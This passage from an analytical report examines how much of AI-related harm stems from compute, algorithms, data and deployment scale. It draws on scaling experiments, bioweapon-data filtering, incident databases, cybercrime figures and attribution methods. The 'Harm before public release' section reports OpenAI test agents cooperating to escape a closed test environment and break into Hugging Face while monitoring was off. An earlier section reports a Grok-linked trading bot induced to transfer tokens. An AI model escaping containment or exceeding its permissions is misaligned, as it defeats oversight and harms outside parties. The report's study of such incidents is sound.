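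They began by removing modern components, such as the optimiser or the method of encoding word order, from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the change from LSTMs to transformers, predicts a 21.7-fold reduction, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold reduction. Even without considering scale, algorithmic improvements overlap too much for the total to be calculated from their separate effects.

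The researchers then trained models of different sizes. The modern transformer's compute saving over the older one was about the same at every size, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to a typical 2023 budget of $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP gives a total saving of about 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that comes from the move from LSTMs to transformers and the adoption of Chinchilla's balance between model size and data, both of which save more compute in larger runs. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, all the changes together might save only about 20-fold.

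A fixed split between compute and algorithms can't describe progress of this kind, because extra compute also increases the benefit of algorithms that developers already have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the problem with an extreme case. If $A$ is now the quality of algorithms and $C$ is capability, suppose that

$$C=\min(A,K)\,K.$$

Let $A$ and $K$ both rise from 10 to 1,000, so that capability rises from 100 to a million. Increasing compute alone would raise capability to 10,000, while improving algorithms alone would leave it at 100. On a logarithmic scale, compute and algorithms each get half the credit if compute changes first, but compute gets all of it if algorithms change first. Freezing compute at 10 would have prevented the whole increase, even though compute gets only half the credit when it changes first.

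The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which old algorithm researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all contain the same efficiency improvement, in which each token uses only part of the network. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two compared with ordinary transformers. An estimate that algorithms account for 40% of recent progress could become 0% for the same models with a different baseline.

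The experiments are small, however. The largest model has 29 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of Chinchilla's size, so the 3,360-fold figure relies on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI described the extrapolation in an earlier version of the paper as heroic. The two scale-dependent changes still explain most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues vary the difference between the two scaling exponents by 25%. But nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

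*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another reading of the result, that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute had stopped growing, they might have worked harder on improvements that help small models. Past data therefore can't show how much a limit on compute would slow algorithmic progress.

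### Better models from smaller training runs

A driver that accounts for most past progress should help to predict which new models are best. For several years training compute did this quite well, but three OpenAI models show how the relationship weakened. The capability scores come from the benchmark study by Ho and colleagues:

| Model | Released | Training compute | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
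| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Baseline | 1.60 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 10 times GPT-4's in initial training | 2.09 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5's | 2.65 |

Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that it reinforced doubts about scaling inside AI companies. But *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* finds that GPT-4.5 performs about as well as its extra compute would predict, or better. It takes the trend from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months and extends it from GPT-4. Those models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and presumably used similar algorithms, so most of the difference between them comes from compute.

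Training compute predicted GPT-4.5's performance fairly well but did not predict that GPT-5, which used less of it, would overtake GPT-4.5 within six months. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for initial training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training much more productive. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer who would have spent 200 million dollars on initial training and 2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending 20 million on initial training and the same 2 million on post-training.

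The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run, so it doesn't show that compute had become unimportant. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. If experiments are included, GPT-5's development probably used more compute than GPT-4.5's. An analyst who counts only the final run will credit algorithms with improvements that also needed a great deal of experimental compute.

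The trend also depends on which models are counted. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. The largest runs often didn't produce the best models. Epoch AI expected this to change because it thought developers couldn't keep expanding post-training so quickly, and it predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 without publishing its training compute. Developers of other closed models from 2026 have generally kept theirs secret too, so outsiders can't check whether the largest runs are producing the best models again.

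Inference compute complicates the relationship further. On some mathematics benchmarks, a reasoning model's score rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of tokens it generates increases tenfold. Capability therefore depends on how much computation a user can pay for as well as on how the developer trained the model. With $I$ for the inference compute used on a task, the first link in the chain from compute to harm becomes

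$$C=f(K,D,A,I).$$

An attacker with a large budget may get better performance from a model than its standard benchmark score indicates. A regulation based only on training compute would not account for that difference.

The cost of inference also affects how developers train models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, write that the most advanced models train on up to a hundred times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla law recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. At that upper limit, Chinchilla's compute would train a model of 7 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. This model would cost about a tenth as much to run as Chinchilla, but a balanced training run could achieve its loss of 2.031 with only a sixth of the compute. Two models with the same training compute and identical algorithms can therefore differ considerably in capability.

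### Data as a limit

The Chinchilla law also shows why data could limit progress. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers increase model size and data in equal proportion, they need about 2.2 times as much data each year. A company that trains on 15 trillion tokens now would need about 170 trillion in three years and almost 1,900 trillion in six. Training smaller models on more tokens would use up the supply of data sooner.

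The supply of human-written text doesn't grow nearly that fast. Most of the public training sets that Patel and Han studied are selections from the same collection of web pages, and they point out that more careful selection can improve a fixed collection only so much. Developers can train on the same text several times, but repeating it dozens of times works less well than training on a larger set of lower average quality. A shortage of text has not stopped progress so far, though. Developers have selected text more carefully, generated some of their own, and built practice tasks for post-training.

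Patel and Han measured the effect of better data selection directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published method for building and training models, along with public training sets. They trained combinations of these methods and training sets with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while changing the model helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Data therefore account for about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Researchers who ignored the change in data would have attributed the whole gain to algorithms.

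Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Their figures for compute savings suggest more overlap. Multiplying the separate savings of 12-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold, but they measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Either the improvements overlap or the benchmark scores don't rise steadily with compute. In both cases, multiplying the separate savings overstates what developers gained from making the two changes together.

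The result may not hold for the largest models. Small models can't store much, so careful data selection probably helps them more. Patel and Han also warn that saving compute may not have been the main benefit of better model designs, many of which made very large training runs possible by keeping them from failing or running out of memory. An experiment with small models measures little of that benefit.

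In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) makes a similar case for the most advanced models. Even the success of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from a score, depended partly on data. A model learns nothing if every attempt fails, and better initial training had made models good enough to succeed sometimes. AI companies' spending is consistent with this view. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated tasks, called environments, that models practise on.

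Synthetic data, which AI models generate for training other models, blurs the distinction between data and compute. DistilBERT, an early model that learned from a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. This is a roughly thirtyfold gain in efficiency if analysts count only the compute used to train DistilBERT. If they also count the compute used to train BERT, the gain disappears for the first small model, though it may return if developers train many small models from one large one.

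A company can also get around a shortage of text by using compute to generate data, as long as the generated data are good enough. Patel and Han did not test this and consider it one of the most important open questions. If synthetic data work well, a limit on data becomes largely a limit on compute. If they don't, additional compute will lose much of its value, as it does for the developer in the Chinchilla example who can't get more text.

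Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow a very fast acceleration of AI research but not stop it. The paper responds to sceptics who object that AI systems would first need data from each profession. Patel and Han cite a related point from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that many past improvements in data came from trying different selections and seeing which produced the best model, and that AI systems could do this kind of work. Data quality would then depend on AI capability and on the compute available for experiments, so it couldn't count as a fully separate driver of capability growth.

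### Removing dangerous text

Researchers can estimate how much data contributes to a specific risk by removing some of it and retraining the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biological knowledge that could help somebody make a weapon. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design and used the same amount of compute, so differences between them should come from the data.

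O'Brien and colleagues searched the training data for documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious biological vocabulary. Their stronger filter removed all such documents, about 8% of the main training set and 9% of a smaller set used at the end. A weaker version used a separate AI model to review the flagged documents in the final set and put harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training. To train every model on the same number of tokens, they repeated some of the remaining documents for the filtered models.

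The researchers tested the models with questions about topics such as virology and the history of bioweapons. They had to choose the questions carefully, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for random guessing. On a harder version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not clearly decline.

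O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and the models resisted relearning the missing knowledge much better than models with other safeguards did. Safeguards added after training failed much sooner, and some failed even when the additional text had nothing to do with biology.

The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is probably the closest anyone has come to a causal test of how data affects a specific AI risk. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had to separate drivers that had changed together for a decade, whereas O'Brien and colleagues deliberately changed one of them. The data determined what the models knew about a dangerous subject but left their overall ability about the same, so a general capability score would miss the effect.

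The experiment still doesn't give data a percentage share. Removing the text eliminated nearly all the measured knowledge, but a model with the same data and no training compute wouldn't know anything either, so this reasoning would attribute 100% of the knowledge to each. To see how the two combine, researchers would have to train models of several sizes with different amounts of hazardous text, much as Patel and Han combined model designs with training sets. Larger models might, for example, work out some of the missing facts from the remaining biology text.

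It is also unclear how far the result applies to other models and risks. Each model used about $2.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ rule, which is 4% of Chinchilla's compute. The test measures factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. Filtering would probably work less well against cyberattacks, because much of the text that teaches hacking also teaches ordinary programming.

When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models could use the dangerous information in it and answered well. A different safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied documents. A model that can search the web may therefore recover much of what filtering removed, at least where the information is public. The researchers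 note that such a model would add little to the risk if a person could find and use the same documents without it.

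## How much of the harm is due to the scale of deployment

Models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous facts could still use those facts when somebody supplied a document containing them, so the danger a model poses depends partly on what people connect it to. It also depends on how many people use the model and for what. These conditions may explain more of the harm from AI than capability does.

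*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the fullest case for this view. It separates the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products, which each happen at their own pace. In a programming example from Narayanan's slides, language models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product, and people making simple apps with it are early adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind capability because institutions and regulators limit its speed. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. If this view is right, a jump in benchmark scores adds little harm until people adopt products that use the improved models, and institutions have time to react.

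*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of past technologies. Another objection is that some harms need very little adoption. A bank may take ten years to approve an AI tool, but a criminal could use one to attack the bank before then. A few very capable systems could therefore harm many organisations that never adopted AI.

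Suppose that $n$ users each cause average damage $h$ in a year, and that one advanced system has a probability $p$ of causing a loss $L$. Expected annual harm is then

$$nh+pL.$$

Suppose a billion users each cause a dollar of damage a year, and one system has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. Each source adds $1 billion to expected annual harm, so widespread use accounts for half of the total. In 99 years out of 100, however, it would account for all of the recorded harm. Incident records can therefore support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of everyday harms but provide little evidence about rare ones.

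### What deployment includes

Jackson and colleagues assess AI systems as a whole, including their tools and interfaces, rather than the model alone. By that standard, "deployment scale" combines at least five quantities:

| Component | How it can increase harm | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | More people can misuse a system or be hurt by it | Company announcements, surveys and web traffic |
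| Intensity of use | Each user relies on the system more often or for riskier tasks | Occasional company reports |
| Permissions and tools | A bad answer becomes a payment, a deletion or an attack | Very little |
| Release of model weights | Anyone with the hardware can run copies that the developer can't monitor or withdraw | Downloads, but not use |
| Use inside developers | The newest systems act before the public has access to them | Mostly what developers disclose |

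The number of users is the easiest aspect of deployment scale to measure. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures collected by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They estimate that weekly US users of all AI chatbots rose from about 34 million to 243 million over the same period.

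A count of users gives the same weight to someone who asks for a recipe and someone who confides in a chatbot over thousands of messages. In an October 2025 survey cited by Mengesha and colleagues, 35% of US adults under 50 said they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. Intensity of use also matters among malicious users. Anthropic identified 793 of them between March 2025 and February 2026, and the median one sought help with about 15 different attack techniques. They are a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of users, but could account for a large part of the harm.

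The harm a model causes can depend on its permissions, even when the model and its users stay the same. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reported harms, includes a case in which somebody reportedly induced a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. A chatbot without access to a wallet could have written the same reply without causing a financial loss.

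A single share of harm for "deployment" would not separate harm due to the number of users from harm due to the permissions AI systems are given. The distinction matters for policy because an age limit reduces the number of users, while a rule that a person must approve each payment reduces permissions.

### What the incident databases count

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) has about ten times as many entries as AIID, although both rely mainly on news reports. It listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026. AIID's incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July, according to its editor Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

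Part of the gap comes from definitions. The OECD counts hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm, and these made up 37% of its entries in May. Its September hazards included a warning by the head of the Australian bank ANZ about job losses and a call by experts for US-China talks.

Duplicates also inflate the OECD's total. Its software groups articles over a four-day window, so a report on a lawsuit months after an event can be counted as a new incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm, they found 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one case remained in 2024 and three in 2025. The monitor can also merge unrelated events, as in one entry that combines a security breach by OpenAI's agents with a copyright lawsuit.

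The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies 1,600 incidents, all of which come from AIID according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, so it isn't a third independent count. A language model assigns the labels. In a pilot study of ten incidents, reported in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two human experts agreed only weakly on severity, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the experts' final ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but a trend in severity would still depend on judgements that experts often dispute.

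*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) removed duplicates and entries without actual harm from the OECD monitor, then merged it with two other databases, AIID and AIAAIC. The merged data contained 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 6,129 were in neither AIID nor AIAAIC, so even a careful count from one source can leave out most of the known cases.

The totals also depend on which incidents get noticed. AIID added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, compared with 108 in Atherton's earlier roundup, which covered November to January. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports about an election there and worked backwards through the local news. Without those 15, the increase falls from 37% to 23%. Some of the other new entries describe events from as long ago as 2020. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence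 incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that totals for past years keep changing because of such late additions.

The databases give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. By the MIT AI Risk Initiative's labels, the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the share that people caused intentionally has risen. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all incidents. We would expect this pattern if harm grew mainly because more people had access to cheap tools. But journalists find a fake video of a president much easier to report than a flawed credit-scoring system, so part of the pattern may come from what gets into the news.

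### How the denominator changes the trend

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a count of incidents mixes three things. In symbols,

$$N=r\,E\,h,$$

where $E$ is exposure, the amount of use that could lead to harm, $h$ is the harm per unit of exposure, and $r$ is the fraction of cases that reach the database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise AI's part in it, keep a record and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. If a case had a 70% chance of passing each of these six stages, the database would contain 12% of all cases. At 80% per stage it would contain 26%, so the count would more than double with no change in harm.

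Robotaxis are a good case for calculating a rate, because US regulators require operators to report crashes. Operators reported 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which damaged property rather than injuring people. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.5 crashes per million miles. At the 2024 rate, the miles driven in 2025 would have produced about 1,760 crashes. Growth in deployment therefore accounts for more than the whole increase in crashes, because the lower crash rate offset part of its effect.

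The mileage is uncertain, though. Waymo, the largest operator, publishes only occasional mileage milestones, so the researchers scaled up its miles using two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%, and averaged them. The 49% estimate alone would give 4.4 crashes per million miles in 2025, and the 68% estimate alone would give 7.5. The rate fell by 54% in one case and 21% in the other. The 68% is Waymo's share of crash reports, which equals its share of miles only if its cars crash as often as other operators' cars.

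The same reversal appears in other data:

| Harm | Denominator | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi crashes | Year | 537 | 1,021 | +90% |
| Robotaxi crashes | Million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 | −42% |
| Harmful chatbot responses about self-harm, US | Year | 2.4 million | 4 million | +67% |
| Harmful chatbot responses about self-harm, US | Conversation in which a user seeks support | 60% | 33% | −44% |
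| AIID incidents | Year | 233 | 362 | +55% |
| AIID incidents | 100 million weekly ChatGPT users | 106 | 63 | −41% |

The chatbot figures, also from Mengesha and colleagues, cover responses that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The fall in harmful responses per conversation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers estimated the number of harmful responses rather than counting them. They multiplied an estimated number of conversations by failure rates from OpenAI's tests of its own models, and applied those rates to every company's chatbots. The rate per conversation is therefore an average of OpenAI's results, and would be wrong if other chatbots had improved more slowly. When they allowed for uncertainty in their estimates, the researchers gave a 59% weight to the conclusion that use rose while harm per use fell, and 10% to the conclusion that both rose.

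The yearly AIID counts come from the AI Index, as reported by the cybersecurity firm RockCyber. TechRound reports a different count for 2025, 346 incidents. The last row divides the AI Index counts by the average of ChatGPT's weekly users at the start and end of each year. This is a poor denominator, because many incidents involve fake videos, facial recognition or vehicles, which have nothing to do with ChatGPT. The calculation also assumes that the fraction of incidents recorded stayed the same. If that fraction had halved, harm per user would have risen by 19%.

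The OECD uses another denominator, all AI news, and notes that incidents have fallen as a share of it. But coverage also grows when investors become more enthusiastic or companies release new products, so the share could fall even if AI became more dangerous. A useful denominator has to measure opportunities for the particular harm. Miles driven do this fairly well for crashes, but most harms in the databases have no comparable measure.

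### What cybercrime losses can't show

Cybercrime losses measure harm more directly than news reports do, but they are just as hard to attribute to AI. Losses reported to the FBI roughly doubled from 10.3 billion dollars in 2022 to 20.9 billion in 2025. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that they rose 26% in 2025, which is about 4.3 billion dollars.

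HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that complaints rose from 859,532 to 1,008,597 in the same year, an increase of 17%. The average loss per complaint therefore grew by only about 7%. The rise in complaints could mean that AI helps criminals reach more people, but it could equally mean that victims have become more willing to report or that criminals have hired more staff.

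Cryptocurrency is another possible explanation for the rise in losses. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) reports that losses in complaints involving cryptocurrency rose from $9.2 billion to $11.3 billion. That $2.1 billion rise is about half of the year's total increase. The two explanations overlap, since a criminal can use a cloned voice to ask for payment in cryptocurrency.

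The FBI began counting complaints that mention AI in its 2025 report. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. This is 4.3% of all reported losses. Even if there had been no such losses in 2022, these complaints would account for only about 8% of the increase in reported losses since then.

The 893 million could be far too low, because many victims can't tell that AI wrote a message or imitated a voice. It could also be too high as a measure of uplift, because some victims would have lost money to an ordinary scam anyway, and a complaint about a fake AI investment fund mentions AI even if the criminals used none.

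The Consumer Federation of America estimates that online crime cost 148 billion dollars in 2025, including 6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. The larger estimate corrects for unreported crime, but AI's share is still 4.3%, so it adds no new evidence about AI's role.

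Nor can the totals separate deployment from capability, because they combine all four terms of SaferAI's harm formula.

Data on particular industries can be even harder to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether AI-enabled attacks were causing more data breaches at large financial firms. The telecoms company Verizon recorded 117 breaches at such firms in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attributed the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations contributed data. Since no source recorded how much AI contributed to the breaches, they declined to say whether AI-enabled breaches were increasing.

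### Harm before public release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), a summary of METR's investigation by the research group MINT, describes an operation of about 1,200 agents. Monitoring software would have alerted OpenAI's security staff more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running during the tests.

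Anthropic's models also reached outside systems during tests. MINT's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that in one evaluation, Claude was told it had no internet access when it did, and a fictional target had the same name as a real website.

These incidents are good evidence that AI can do harm without any public adoption. A limit on the number of customers would not have prevented them. Anthropic had connected its evaluation to the live internet by mistake, so access was part of the cause, but OpenAI's agents got past their restrictions themselves. According to the OECD's monitor, they worked together to escape a closed test environment and exploited a vulnerability to break into Hugging Face. A capable system can sometimes gain access that its developer never gave it, so permissions and capability aren't fully separate causes. Narayanan and Kapoor could also point out that missing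 monitors and badly configured tests are failures of institutions. Their critics could reply that adoption taking decades is of little help if the most capable systems can do damage before it begins.

Nobody can estimate from the databases how common such incidents are. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, only 2% of incidents happened before deployment. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies providing or deploying AI systems report fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. Few outsiders see an accident inside a developer unless it reaches another company's systems, so the share of pre-deployment incidents may be low mostly because developers don't disclose them.

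### Data that would permit attribution

To attribute harm to scale more accurately, researchers would first need figures on how much AI is used for each task. OpenAI has reported that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the chatbot estimates above depend on that one statistic. Similar figures from other companies would show whether the result holds beyond ChatGPT. For agents, exposure might be measured by the number of payments they make or the hours they have access to company systems.

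Researchers also need to know what AI systems had permission to do. The OECD's monitor assigns many incidents an autonomy level, from AI that only supports a person to AI that acts on its own. A language model infers these levels from news articles, and the monitor doesn't report how many AI systems operate at each level. An analyst can therefore count incidents involving autonomous agents but can't tell whether such agents cause more harm per hour of use than less autonomous systems.

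Incident reports should state what the AI did, who provided and deployed it, and whether the harm would probably have happened anyway. Current laws will not produce many such public reports. The EU AI Act requires developers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to authorities, but it doesn't require the authorities to publish the reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply to only a few developers and the most serious events, and don't require public disclosure either.

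Even complete reports can't show what would have happened without AI. For that, researchers need comparison groups, such as organisations that adopt the same system at different times. If $Y^0$ and $Y^1$ are the rates of harm before and after the early group adopts it, the estimated effect is

$$(Y^1_{\text{early}}-Y^0_{\text{early}})-(Y^1_{\text{late}}-Y^0_{\text{late}}).$$

Suppose some banks let AI agents make payments from January, while others wait until the following year. Mistaken payments per 100,000 accounts rise from 40 to 70 at the early banks and from 40 to 55 at the others. The agents account for 15 of the 30 extra mistakes at the early banks if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Researchers could partly check that assumption by comparing the groups' trends before January. They could also repeat the comparison with banks that gave their agents narrower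 permissions.

Fraud is harder to study this way because the criminals' adoption of AI matters more than the victims'. A gang with a voice-cloning tool can call customers of every bank, including banks that use no AI. Losses would rise at banks with and without AI, so comparing them would show no effect even if AI had caused the whole increase. A more useful study would compare regions where access to AI changed with regions where it did not. The US directive of June 2026 on foreign access to two Anthropic models created such a difference. But attackers could have switched to other models, so a study of the directive would measure the effect of losing those two models rather than the effect of AI.

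## Whether shares can be assigned when drivers interact

Comparison groups can show the effect of a single change, such as giving AI agents permission to make payments. But compute, data and deployment usually grow at the same time, and growth in one can make growth in another more harmful. For example, a more capable model does more damage if more criminals use it. When drivers interact this way, there is no single correct way to divide the increase in harm among them. Depending on which standard method is used, one driver's share of the same increase can range from about a quarter to more than four fifths.

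### Four ways to divide one increase

Suppose that annual losses from some kind of AI-enabled fraud rise from 20 million dollars to 240 million. Growth in compute multiplies losses by 1.5, growth in data by 2 and growth in deployment by 4. We assume that these factors are exact and simply multiply, which gives the loss for every combination of old and new drivers:

| Compute | Data | Deployment | Annual loss (millions of dollars) |
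|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 20 |
| New | Old | Old | 30 |
| Old | New | Old | 40 |
| Old | Old | New | 80 |
| New | New | Old | 60 |
| New | Old | New | 120 |
| Old | New | New | 160 |
| New | New | New | 240 |

The problem is to divide the rise of 220 million.

The simplest method changes one driver at a time and leaves the others at their old values, which shows the effect each driver would have had alone. Compute then adds 10 million, data 20 million and deployment 60 million. These add up to 90 million, so the other 130 million arises only when drivers change together. Climate scientists run experiments of this kind, changing only greenhouse gases, for example, or only volcanic and solar influences.

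Stein and Alpert (1993) showed how to break down the remainder in *Factor Separation in Numerical Simulations*, which studied how mountains and surface fluxes affected rainfall in a Mediterranean cyclone, separately and together. The interaction between two drivers is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. Compute and data together add 40 million, which is 10 million more than they add separately. By the same calculation, the interaction between compute and deployment adds 30 million, and the one between data and deployment adds 60 million. The last 30 million arises only when all three drivers are present. These terms account for the whole increase, but they don't assign the 130 million from interactions to individual drivers.

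Another method starts from the new values and returns one driver at a time to its old value. Without growth in compute, losses would be 160 million, so compute accounts for 80 million. Data accounts for 120 million and deployment for 180 million. The total is 380 million, or 173% of the rise, because the method counts each interaction once for every driver involved in it. The 180 million is still a correct measure of how much lower losses would be if deployment had not grown.

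For Shapley values, we average over the six orders in which the three drivers could change. Compute adds 10 million if it changes first, 20 million if it comes after data alone, 40 million after deployment alone and 80 million if it changes last. The average is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(10)+\tfrac{1}{6}(20)+\tfrac{1}{6}(40)+\tfrac{1}{3}(80)=40.$$

Data gets 65 million and deployment 115 million. This divides each interaction equally among the drivers involved. Deployment, for instance, gets its own 60 million, plus 15 and 30 million as its halves of the two-way interactions and 10 million as its third of the three-way interaction. Shapley values show how to divide the whole increase if there is no reason to prefer one order over another.

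Energy analysts often use the logarithmic mean Divisia index (LMDI) to explain changes in emissions. If driver $i$ multiplies harm by $r_i$, its contribution is

$$\Delta_i=\frac{H_{\text{end}}-H_{\text{start}}}{\ln H_{\text{end}}-\ln H_{\text{start}}}\;\ln r_i.$$

LMDI assigns about $36 million to compute, $61 million to data and $123 million to deployment. Deployment gets exactly twice as much as data because data doubled while deployment quadrupled, which is two doublings. LMDI therefore measures each driver's contribution to proportional growth and converts it to dollars. SaferAI's shares of the uplift in cyberattacks work the same way because they also divide the logarithm of harm.

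| Method | Compute | Data | Deployment | Unassigned | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change one driver | 10 | 20 | 60 | 130 | What would this driver have done alone? |
| Remove one driver's growth | 80 | 120 | 180 | −160 | How much lower would losses be without its growth? |
| Shapley values | 40 | 65 | 115 | 0 | What is its share if every order counts equally? |
| LMDI | 36 | 61 | 123 | 0 | How much of the proportional growth did it provide? |

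Deployment's share of the increase is 27% by the first method and 82% by the second. Shapley values give 52% and LMDI gives 56%, a small difference compared with the likely uncertainty about deployment's effect. The Shapley share would be 38% if deployment had multiplied losses by 2 instead of 4, and 58% if it had multiplied them by 8. Measuring deployment better would probably be more useful than deciding between Shapley values and LMDI.

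A less obvious weakness of Shapley values is that they depend on how the analyst groups the drivers. Suppose we merge compute and data into "capability", which multiplies losses by 3. Deployment now adds 60 million if it changes first and 180 million if it changes last, so its Shapley value rises from 115 to 120 million, even though the fraud itself is unchanged. If we instead keep compute and data separate and split deployment into number of users and permissions, each of which doubles losses, their combined value is about 122 million. Deployment's LMDI contribution is 123 million in all these cases. Modelling groups that want to compare Shapley shares therefore need to use the same list of drivers.

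LMDI avoids this problem but works only if harm is a product of its drivers, so it doesn't fit a model in which AI adds to the harm attackers would do anyway, such as the earlier formula for attackers' access. It also fails if harm starts at zero, as it would for an attack that didn't exist before AI.

### Drivers that grow together

In the fraud example we know the whole table, but real data usually contain only the first and last rows. Nobody observes what losses would have been if data had grown and compute hadn't. A model in which compute multiplies losses by 3 and data has no effect fits the two observed totals equally well. With that model, LMDI would attribute 97 million to compute and nothing to data.

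If the drivers rise in step every year, more years of observations won't separate their effects. Compute and data rise this way whenever developers follow a scaling law, and Ho and colleagues had the same difficulty separating compute from algorithms. None of the four attribution methods can fix this, because they all take the model's factors as given. Researchers need cases where only one driver changed, such as the language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data.

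### Thresholds

Drivers may also have no effect until they reach a certain level. Suppose the fraud works only if AI can hold a convincing phone conversation, which takes more compute and more data, and criminals have wide access to it. Losses then stay at 20 million dollars unless compute, data and deployment all grow, in which case losses jump to 240 million. Changing one driver at a time attributes none of the 220 million increase to any driver, while removing one at a time attributes all of it to each. Shapley values give each driver 73 million only because the rule treats three necessary conditions alike. LMDI gives no answer, because no driver has a multiplier of its own.

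The reverse can happen when either of two conditions is enough to cause the harm. Suppose an attacker can get the same dangerous fact from a model trained on it or from a web search. Neither filtering the training data nor blocking the search would prevent the harm on its own. Removing one driver at a time would therefore give both a share of zero, and a regulator might wrongly conclude that neither matters, although removing both would prevent the harm.

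### Feedback between drivers

Deployment brings in revenue that buys compute, people's use of AI supplies training data, and AI helps researchers build better AI. The discussion so far has left out these interactions and treated each driver as growing independently.

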